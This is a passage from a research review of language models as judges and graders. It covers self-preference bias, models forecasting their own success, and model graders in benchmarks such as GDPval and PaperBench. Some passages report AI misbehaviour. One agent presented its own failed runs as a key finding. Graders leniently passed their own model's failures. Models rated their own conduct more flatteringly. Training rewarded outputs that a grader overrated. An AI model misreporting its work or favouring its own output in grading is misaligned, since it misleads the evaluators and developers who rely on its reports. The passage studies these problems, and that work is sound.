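The simplest remedy is to remove names and labels, which prevents the effects that Chae and colleagues found. Removing them doesn't help if a judge responds to its own style or repeats its own mistakes. Rewriting all answers in one style can reduce the effect of style. When Chen and colleagues did this, the bias score of the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But this requires another model, and its rewriting could hide real differences in quality.

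Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly than when they graded each answer alone. Using a panel of five judges from different model families also reduced it. The ratio for GPT-5's faulty programs fell from 20.2 with GPT-5 as the judge to 4.2 with the panel's majority vote. It stayed above 1 partly because judges from different companies often made the same mistakes. Having GPT-5 reason for longer made no clear difference.

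Telling a model to be fair seems to achieve very little. Barzdukas and colleagues reminded Llama-3.1-8B about self-preference in the prompt, and it corrected none of the choices in which it had wrongly preferred its own summary. They then edited the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads. The most effective edits reversed 97% of these unjustified choices, but they also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which the model had rightly preferred its own summary. An edit that simply made the model choose the other summary would also reverse both kinds of choice. Further training corrected 49% of the unjustified choices and changed 11% of the justified ones.

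### What carries over to ratings of AI's abilities

Studies of time savings could have several of these problems, because the rater reads the output of its own model family. The closest evidence on how Claude judges the success of Claude conversations is the test with programs, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more lenient towards its own failures than towards other models'. Researchers could measure how much this inflates the estimated success rates by having models from other companies judge the same conversations.

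In exposure ratings, the rater is given only a description of a task, such as preparing a tax return, so it has no output of its own to favour. The rubric doesn't have to name a model either. The ratings could still be biased if the prompt tells the rater which model it is and the rubric asks about that same model, or if the rater tends to favour AI in general. None of these experiments tested exposure ratings, so it is unknown whether either effect occurs there.

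Some evidence suggests that models favour AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models predicted salaries about 10% higher when only the job's title changed to one related to AI. Models also recommended AI unusually often when asked about careers, studies and investments. A model that overrates what AI jobs pay could plausibly also overrate what AI can do, though these are different errors. All models could share this second error, so the small differences between companies' models in the British study do not rule it out.

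Even a small effect could matter for counts of highly exposed jobs. A quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is about 4% of the scale's range. If the model that gave the highest scores in the British study had scored every job 0.04 higher, the share of jobs above 0.5 would have risen from over a third to about half.

Researchers could easily test this by having one model rate the same tasks several times, changing only the identity the prompt gives the model and the name of the AI system in the rubric. If scores rise when the two names match, the identity effect applies to exposure too. To test for a general bias towards AI, they could describe a tool's abilities in the same words in two prompts, calling it AI in one and ordinary software in the other.

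## Experiments on whether models can predict their own success

Researchers show a model a task and, before it starts, ask for the probability that it will succeed. They have it attempt the task separately, then compare its predictions with its results over many tasks. Because the model has no output of its own when it makes the prediction, it can't be biased towards that output, and the prediction depends on how well it can judge the task and its own ability.

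Suppose a model predicts an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks but solves only 50%. It is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its predictions are also useless for choosing between tasks, because the solved and failed tasks all have the same prediction. The AUC counts these ties as half, so it is 0.5, the same as chance.

Now suppose the model predicts 90% for half of the tasks and 70% for the other half, then solves 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second. The average prediction is still 0.80 and the overconfidence still 0.30. But there are now 2,500 ways to pair a solved task with a failed one. The solved task has the higher prediction in 1,600 of them, and the two tie in 800:

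AUC = (1,600 + 0.5 × 800) ÷ 2,500 = 0.80

Someone who has seen these results knows that the model succeeds at only 20% of the tasks it rates at 70%, and can give those tasks to a person. The model can't adjust for this without the results. If it attempts every task it rates above 50%, it will attempt all 100, as it would have with the useless predictions.

### Predictions before any attempt

Barkan and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models on 1,140 tasks that each required a short Python program. In the prompt, they warned the models that failing after a positive prediction would have serious consequences, and they allowed only a percentage as the answer. They also switched off hidden reasoning, because a model that reasons first could solve the whole task before making its prediction.

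Every model overestimated its success rate, and most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (measured by AUC). More capable Claude models were less overconfident and also seemed better at making this distinction. But most Claude models had a lower AUC than several Llama and GPT models. Those two families showed no trend with capability, so a more capable model is not always a better judge of what it can do.

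### Nine contracts in a row

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts, one after another. The model could decline a contract or write a program, which earned it $1 if correct and lost it $1 if incorrect. It could see all its earlier decisions, programs and results, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

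The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, adjusting the list slightly for two models released later. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts, so half of the contracts at each position were solvable, whatever had come before. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

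GPT-4.1 kept predicting success and accepting contracts at nearly the same rate despite its failures, and its profit stayed at about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUC did not improve, so it hadn't become better at recognising which tasks it could solve. Its profit rose because it accepted fewer contracts, and its predictions were already good enough that the ones it turned down were more often those that would have lost money. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, but no model's average predicted chance of success fell as low as 50%.

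GPT-4.1's poor result was not due to erratic choices. Nearly all of each model's decisions fitted a simple rule of accepting a contract if the predicted chance of success was above some threshold. The threshold also reveals how heavily a model's choices weigh losses against gains. At the threshold *p*, accepting is exactly as good as declining:

*p* × value of winning $1 + (1 − *p*) × value of losing $1 = 0

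For example, if the threshold is 70% and winning a dollar is worth 1, losing a dollar must be worth −0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about −2.3. All the models were risk averse in this sense, needing better than even odds to accept.

This caution would have helped the models if their probabilities had been accurate. But suppose a model predicts 85% for a group of contracts of which it can solve only 40%. It accepts them because 85% is above its 70% threshold. Its estimate implies an average profit of 0.85 − 0.15, or 70 cents per contract, but it actually loses 20 cents. Losses like this cancel the profit from good contracts, so a model can follow a sensible rule and still earn nothing. Accepting every contract broke even in this experiment, but it would have lost an average of 40 cents per contract if only 30% had been solvable.

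Barkan and colleagues take the consistent thresholds as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. However, each model gave its probability and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written.

### Predictions during and after the work

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix a problem in an existing software project. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated their chance of success after each call.

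Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about the problem, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised their AUC at first, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and the AUC fell below its starting value. Several of them discriminated much better again when asked to reflect on the finished solution. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better at the end than at the start, and models with hidden reasoning did no better than those without.

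In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with newer models and 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A fresh copy of the same model made each prediction after reading the task and the project's code and, in some cases, the proposed fix.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction after the work | AUC before | AUC after | AUC after, told to look for bugs |
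|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models predicted success rates more than twice their actual ones. Gemini's predictions averaged 99% before it started work. The models were also overconfident about fixes written by other companies' models, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

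Each model distinguished successes from failures slightly better before seeing the fix than after, though with only 100 tasks none of these differences is significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the model from how hard the task is. In one case, a model predicted a 45% chance of success before seeing the fix, because the right name for a browser setting would be hard to find without outside documentation. Another copy of the model predicted 82% after reading a tidy fix, but the fix failed.

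In this study, confidence fell as the work progressed, whereas the Sonnet models' confidence in the earlier study did not. Claude Opus 4.5's average predicted chance of success dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its real success rate. The drop did not predict failure, since it was slightly larger on tasks that ended in success (46 points) than on those that ended in failure (38 points). The two studies' results may differ because Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate copy that read the record of the unfinished work.

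Telling the models to look for bugs made their predictions less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions fell by about the same amount on tasks it solved (11 points) as on tasks it failed (12 points), so they barely got better at distinguishing the two. A statistical correction based on actual results reduced the average gap between stated and actual success rates to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt, but predicting 35% for every task would also have made that gap tiny. Gemini's and Claude's predictions fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones, which is more useful, though the difference could be due to chance.

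### Terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), the most recent test of this kind, covers tasks that an agent does by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a code project. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest openly available models on such tasks, and two small 9-billion-parameter models predicted their own success from the task description alone. The predicted success rates in the table are the actual success rates plus the reported overconfidence.

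| Model | TBLite: solved | TBLite: predicted | Terminal-Bench 2.1: solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

Small models are worse at anticipating their own success, as Suvarna and colleagues conclude, but GLM-5.2 was less overconfident than Qwen3.5-9B because it solved more tasks, not because it predicted lower chances of success. Both models predicted an 88% chance of solving one task, which GLM-5.2 solved in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. Qwen's predictions still had some value, since it predicted only 18% for another task, which it solved once in 32 attempts.

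The researchers also calculated Brier scores, the average squared difference between prediction and result, where lower is better. GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 on TBLite, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. Someone who already knew GLM-5.2's overall success rate, 73%, could have predicted that figure for every task and scored 0.20 or better (0.73 × 0.27). The predictions of GLM-5.2, the best of the three models, were therefore slightly less accurate than this constant prediction. The study included no closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

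### Asking about effort, and training models to judge themselves

Asking models how likely they are to succeed may not be the best way to predict their success. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as how much effort the task took and how able they were to do it.

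Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence did. The best single rating beat confidence by an average of 10.1 AUC points on standard tasks and 6.7 on hard ones for closed models, and by 8.4 and 8.9 points for open models. Some of this gain comes from picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results, which would produce a gain even if all seven were equally good. But effort and ability were the best ratings too often for this to explain the whole gain. Effort worked best for reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence worked best for recalling facts.

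Models gave most of these ratings after answering, so a high effort rating may partly reflect the answer's length. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that asking about effort and ability before the attempt also gives a more reliable signal. Effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence, but converting a rating such as 7 out of 10 into a probability requires a record of past successes and failures.

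Another approach is to train the model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, taught six small open models to choose between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger system. They first had each model answer every question five times to find out which it could solve. Then they either fine-tuned the model on the correct choices or used reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing correctly.

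Training a model to judge its own ability can change that ability. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the choices alone left it with 13% of its original performance in mathematics. Across the six models, this method preserved an average of 34% of the original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved about 100% in both. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-4B's score for choosing correctly from 0.51 to 0.80 in mathematics and from 0.42 to 0.64 in science, where 1 is perfect.

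Attempting the right number of questions was much easier than choosing the right ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on explanations from a stronger model, attempted 82.4% of the mathematics questions and could solve 81.8%. Only 79.0% of its choices about whether to attempt a question were correct, so it would have done better by attempting them all. The version trained with reinforcement learning chose correctly 87.8% of the time. The results are encouraging, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters answering exam-style questions, and long software tasks may be harder to judge.

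### Knowledge of oneself or of AI in general

A model doesn't need any special knowledge of itself to predict its failures, because hard tasks are often hard for all models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) separated self-knowledge from knowledge of models in general by asking models how they themselves would behave and how "capable AI agents in general" would. The study covered nine evaluations. One measured capability, and the rest measured conduct, such as giving in to a user's pushback or lying under pressure. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with a model's measured results.

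| Basis of the prediction | Capability | All nine evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, given only a description | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact questions | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| The model on AI in general, shown the exact questions | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, averaged | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured results, averaged | 0.83 | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own results about as well when the question wasn't about them as when it was. Self-knowledge could add little to predictions of capability, because only about 4% of the reliable variation between subjects was specific to one model. Conduct differed much more between models, but models were still no better at predicting their own conduct. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no more accurate about themselves than smaller models were.

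This is less discouraging than it looks for rating AI's abilities in general, because judging whether AI can do a task mostly requires general knowledge of AI, and the models had some. Averaging several models' answers also helped, as one would expect if each answer is very noisy. But results from real tests of other models were a much better guide than any model's opinion.

Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. The rates of harmful conduct that models predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower than those they predicted for AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back, whatever the subject.

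A model's stated values can also be a poor guide to its behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar had models predict their own conduct by treating each choice as a conflict between their stated values. These predictions correlated at only 0.09 with what the models did, though Blandfort and Pawar cite other studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings.

*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, a 2026 philosophy paper, collects evidence that models contain some information about their own errors that affects when they decline to answer but isn't reflected in their judgments about themselves. In one experiment it cites, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a concept into models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models succeeded in about 20% of trials.

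### Predicting other models' scores

The questions so far were mostly about single tasks, but exposure ratings are about whole kinds of work. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models how well they would do at whole prediction problems, such as predicting one column of a medical or financial dataset from the others. A model's forecast was a less reliable guide to its performance than the spread of its answers on the data, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

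Performance also varied greatly within a subject. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between problems on the same data. If this holds for other kinds of work, broad questions, such as whether AI can analyse financial records, have no single correct answer.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 predict how GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They collected 2,290 results from research papers and gave GPT-5 a description of each test with its name and any scores removed. GPT-5 was off by about 15 points out of 100 on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the average score every time. In a small comparison on the same tests, GPT-5 did better than seven doctoral students, who were off by about 20 points.

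The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.62 to 0.69. GPT-5 was also well above chance at picking the harder of two parts of the same benchmark, particularly when the actual scores were far apart. As with exposure, ranking was easier than estimating the level. About a third of its 100 largest errors in predicting accuracy scores came from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps. The same error would make a model overrate AI's performance on long tasks.

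GPT-5 could have memorized some of the results, but it predicted 79 newly released ones about as well. A more important limitation is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both older than GPT-5, whose training text probably contained a lot about them. The study therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the scores of newer systems.

### Predicting the results of AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two methods for improving an AI system and asked them to predict which had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 was also near chance. GPT-4.1 reached 77% after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier comparisons and given a tool for searching papers.

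The scoring was strict, since a prediction counted as wrong if it changed when the two methods swapped places. The near-chance figures may therefore understate predictive ability. On 45 comparisons about language processing, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time (29 correct answers), while the majority vote of five human experts was right 48.9% of the time (22). With so few comparisons, the size of the system's lead is uncertain. But the experts clearly found the task very hard, so their opinions are a poor standard for checking a model's.

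Newer models do better without any training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much changes such as a new training method or a different mix of data would improve an AI system. Across five settings, the average rank correlation between its predictions and the results of real experiments was 0.51 when the model relied on its existing knowledge and 0.77 when the prompt also included the results of earlier experiments in the same setting. Results from other settings also helped, but less.

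In one setting, the rank correlations of 13 models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without earlier results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with earlier results did slightly better than the best one without. For this kind of prediction, models mostly lack information. Letting a model reason for as long as possible raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it the earlier results raised it to 0.89.

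That information can go out of date quickly. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one model's predictions to train another to propose improvements. The predicting model had a fixed record of past experiments, and as the proposals changed, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Adding the results of new experiments to the record largely prevented this. The training also rewarded proposals that the predictor overrated, which led the other model to make more of them. People who choose projects because a model rates them highly could have the same problem to a lesser degree.

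### Outdated knowledge of AI

A model would probably underrate systems released after its training cutoff. Researchers could test this directly by having one model predict the scores of systems from before and after that date and checking whether it underrates the newer ones, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

The closest evidence is from Wen and colleagues, who also fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Its knowledge ends in September 2021, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%, while GPT-4.1 reached 77% with the same training data. They suspect that GPT-4.1's more recent knowledge of AI research explains part of the difference. But GPT-4.1 is also a much better model, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to its more recent knowledge.

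*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) suggests that models often misjudge where their knowledge stops, so they may fail to warn users when they reach that point. In a test on dated facts, Llama-3.3-70B did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it still claimed to know facts from up to early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the cutoff. Two Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but were right on only 36% to 37%, compared with the 27% expected from guessing.

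A model can also understate how recent its knowledge is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that denied knowing about anything from November 2023 onwards. When the prompt said that its knowledge extended to November, it produced information about a meeting held that month. Researchers therefore can't rely on a stated cutoff to determine which AI systems a model's training data covers. *LLMLagBench* (2025) adds that a model may mix outdated facts into its reasoning without any sign of doing so.

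Overconfidence and outdated knowledge should have opposite effects on exposure ratings. A model that overrates its own abilities may overrate AI in general, while one that has read only about older systems should underrate current ones. It isn't known which effect is larger. Mouchel and colleagues got lower scores after adding recent articles to the prompt, but they added a stricter rule at the same time, which could also explain the drop.

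## Model graders in evaluations of AI

Having an AI system do a task gives better evidence of its ability than asking a model whether AI could do it. But the result, such as a legal memo or a computer program, still has to be judged. Many evaluations now use a model grader, a language model that scores the output or conduct of an AI system. Any mistake the grader makes affects the published score.

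### OpenAI's test on professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems' work with that of professionals in 44 US occupations. The professionals, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished product for each. One task, described in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, is to prepare a quote for a client of a medical equipment manufacturer. The quote must meet World Health Organization standards, which the AI system is expected to find on the web.

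For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with the professional's, without labels showing which was which. Some of the experts could probably still tell, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Each comparison took an expert over an hour on average, so OpenAI also built a grader from GPT-5. The researchers scored every verdict as 1 if the AI's work was better, 0 if the professional's was better and 0.5 for a tie, and measured agreement as

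agreement = 1 − average difference between the two verdicts

The grader's agreement with an expert was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. The gap is small, but neither figure is corrected for chance agreement. For the four OpenAI models whose win rates the study lists, experts preferred the AI's work outright in 29% of comparisons on average. A grader that always chose the professional's work would therefore agree with them 71% of the time, minus half the share of ties. If 10% of comparisons were ties, that would be 66%, about the same as the real grader. This comparison is rough because the 65.7% also covers other companies' models, but it shows that a grader can have respectable agreement with experts even if its choices carry little information about which pieces of work are good. A better test would be to compare the win rates that the grader and the experts give each model.

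Chance also helps explain why agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work nearly always lost. The grader did worst, relative to the experts, on capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to self-preference. That is plausible because the grader was built from GPT-5, but lower agreement alone doesn't show that it was too generous.

The grader also cannot use the internet, run programming languages other than Python or reliably interpret sounds other than speech, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because of such limits. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts and describes the grader as experimental.

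The experts were not a perfect standard either. OpenAI had a second group of experts review work by GPT-5 that had lost its comparison, and in 23% of their ratings they judged GPT-5's version to be better.

### Grading research against a rubric

A long list of small questions may be easier to grade than one large question about which work is better. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI study, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers by writing all the code themselves. With help from an author of each paper, the researchers divided the work into 8,316 requirements, each small enough for an expert who knew the paper to check in under 15 minutes. A submission's score is the weighted share of the requirements it meets.

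Grading one submission by hand took tens of hours, so Starace and colleagues used a model instead. For each requirement, they gave the grader the paper, the rubric and the ten files it had ranked as most relevant. They also had experts grade some submissions and compared several models' grades with the experts'. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a grader finds most of the requirements that deserve a pass and rarely passes the others. Random grading scored 0.49, GPT-4o mini 0.59, GPT-4o 0.73 and o1 0.84. They chose o3-mini, which scored 0.83 and cost about $66 per submission.

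They concluded that o3-mini was a reasonable stand-in for a human. That seems fair for comparing agents, but less so for measuring how much of a paper an agent can reproduce. Suppose a grader is right about 84% of requirements, as o1 was, and errs equally often in both directions. For an agent that really meets 20% of the requirements, the grader would pass 84% of those and wrongly pass 16% of the rest:

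0.20 × 0.84 + 0.80 × 0.16 = 0.296

The agent would score about 30%. An agent that really meets 40% would score 43%, so its lead would be less than 14 points instead of 20. A grader that favours neither agent can therefore still get their scores wrong. The distortion is probably smaller for submissions that are obviously missing most of the work, since a grader is less likely to pass those by mistake.

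Rubrics have since become common. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses them for 91 tasks from four simulated projects in fields such as data science and corporate strategy. HealthBench, the set of medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues used to study self-preference, has more than 48,000 separate criteria. It also includes a test for graders. The five models in Pombal and colleagues' reference panel all scored above 0.6 on this test, within the range that HealthBench's developers consider solid.

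The wording and subject of a criterion can affect self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found more of it for criteria that describe a fault, where meeting the criterion lowers the score, than for those that describe a merit. They also found more for criteria about communication or emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work and has people grade the results. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt, in which AI agents failed all three tasks.

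*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round in October. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), it had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each got one attempt per task, with a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have. A score of 100% means the work meets every requirement Epoch would set for an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

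Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised each of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader that read only the write-up could easily have accepted the finding.

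In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Graded by hand, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

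A moderate difference in average scores can mean a large difference in how much work is usable. If a piece of work has to meet ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 82%, it will meet all ten about 14% of the time (0.82¹⁰). At 65%, it will do so about 1% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the difference in usable work can still be large.

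One explanation for the gap is that benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade, as Hong and colleagues point out, while Epoch's tasks also require judgment. Another is chance, because in a test with 11 tasks and one attempt at each, going from complete success to complete failure on one task moves the average by 9 points. Rankings also depend on which tasks are chosen. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first that same month on a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law and finance, although they found it weak at software engineering. So Epoch's result is good evidence that a benchmark index can miss large differences on a particular organisation's work, but not that Fable 5.2 is better everywhere.

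Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. They could be biased towards their own output, or they may not have recognised what made the human work better, as Roytburg and colleagues found in many cases of apparent self-preference. Either way, if Epoch had relied on these models to grade their own work, it might have concluded that the models were ready to replace its staff.

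### How AI companies and outside evaluators use graders

AI companies use graders to test safety as well as to measure usefulness. Starace and colleagues suggest PaperBench as a measure of how well AI can do AI research on its own, for use under the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These policies require stronger precautions once a model reaches certain capabilities. Anthropic also uses models to judge conduct, for example in its tests for self-preference.

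In a test of dangerous capabilities, a generous grader makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the company may take precautions too early. But in a test of conduct, a generous grader overlooks misbehaviour, so the company may release a model that it should have held back. A company should therefore check separately how often its grader wrongly passes and wrongly fails a model, because a single agreement figure can hide the more dangerous error.

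The human checks that companies report vary widely. OpenAI had experts grade all 220 GDPval tasks and created a separate set of human grades for PaperBench. Anthropic relied on one researcher and a small set of transcripts to check Claude's judgments of its own success. Anthropic also tested whether Claude favours transcripts labelled as its own, but this test covers only one bias and doesn't show whether the ratings are correct.

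Outside evaluators have the advantage of not grading their own product, but many also automate grading. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can give helpful instructions for scientific work. It considers studies of how much AI improves people's performance the best method, but these are slow and expensive. For routine testing, experts therefore write grading guidance, and AISI scores the answers automatically. The scores depend on how well the experts anticipated the answers when writing the guidance.

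Some evaluations don't use model graders. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare every piece of AI work with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5, and that Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. Because people judged the work throughout, a lenient model grader can't explain the increase.

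### The case for model graders

The main argument for model graders is that the realistic alternative is often no grading at all. In GDPval, experts made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model over 220 tasks. At an hour each, that is about a year of full-time work by experienced lawyers, nurses, engineers and others. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth about $86 at typical wages. At that rate, testing one more model would cost around $170,000. In PaperBench, o3-mini could grade one submission for each of the 20 papers for about $1,300 in total, while experts would need hundreds of hours.

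New models come out every few weeks, and developers also want to test many versions they never release. If each test needs a year of expert work, they will run few tests and use small samples. A model grader with known errors that grades thousands of outputs can then be more informative than experts who grade a few dozen very accurately.

Model graders can also apply the same standard to all the work they grade. Experts get tired, differ in taste and sometimes skip details. In GDPval, two experts grading the same piece of work often disagreed, so a score can depend on who graded it. A fixed version of a model with a fixed rubric avoids much of this variation, and anyone with access to both can repeat the grading.

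A reliable grader would also make AI more useful. GPT-5 finished the GDPval tasks about 90 times faster than professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues included the time for an expert to review each result and redo the unsatisfactory ones, the speedup was only 1.12 times. Based on the same figures, the speedup would be about 1.6 times if a reliable grader could do the review instantly.

### The case against

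Running a model grader more times doesn't help if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. If both have learned an outdated tax rule, the grader won't flag the error when the model applies that rule in a client's accounts. A more detailed rubric will help only if whoever wrote it thought to include the correct rule. The model's developers are then least likely to hear about the failures that the grader overlooks.

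High overall accuracy doesn't rule this out. In the programming test by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 was right about 97% of the time, but it passed 38% of its own failures, compared with 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. Imagine that GPT-5 and an unrelated model each fail 20% of the tests. With GPT-5 as the grader, and ignoring any correct programs it marks as wrong, their scores would be:

- GPT-5: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 87.6%
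- the unrelated model: 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.019 = 80.4%

Two equally good models would appear to be 7 points apart.

Model graders are likely to become less reliable as the models they grade improve. Obvious mistakes disappear first, leaving the subtle ones that graders are worst at catching. Validation also goes out of date, because a grader that matched experts on the poor submissions of 2024 may not match them on better work. GDPval showed agreement falling as the AI's work improved, both among experts and between experts and the grader.

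Developers also train models to get high scores from a grader. This can reward outputs that the grader mistakenly overrates, as happened with the predicting model used by Lin and colleagues. A later evaluation with the same grader would then show an improvement that isn't real.

These objections seem strongest where nobody can check the answer independently. If people or computers can check at least some of the grades, evaluators can measure the grader's errors and decide whether they matter for the evaluation.

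### Answers that a computer can check

The most direct safeguard is to use measurements that don't depend on a grader's opinion. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) describes a set of tasks that a computer can score objectively and that human experts also attempted for comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) applies the idea to people working with AI. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. The program's running time can be measured without a grader. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

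PaperBench shows how much a grader can miss by only reading an agent's work. The full version runs each submission from scratch, so an agent cannot get credit for results it has typed in. Another version grades only the code, without running it, which cuts the grading cost by about 85%. For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48. Code that looks right to a grader often doesn't produce the right results, and the code-only version also doesn't grade the other work needed to get them.

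Answer keys can be wrong too. An audit by Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The corrections raised models' scores but left the rankings broadly the same. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch reviewed other organisations' benchmarks in October, it rated one as verified and three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge four others.

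Requiring checkable answers also restricts what an evaluation can cover. Code can measure how fast a program runs, but not whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment is worth running, and Epoch's hand-graded tasks show that models can differ greatly on such work. It makes sense to use code for whatever it can check and a grader only for the rest.

### Human samples, panels and hidden names

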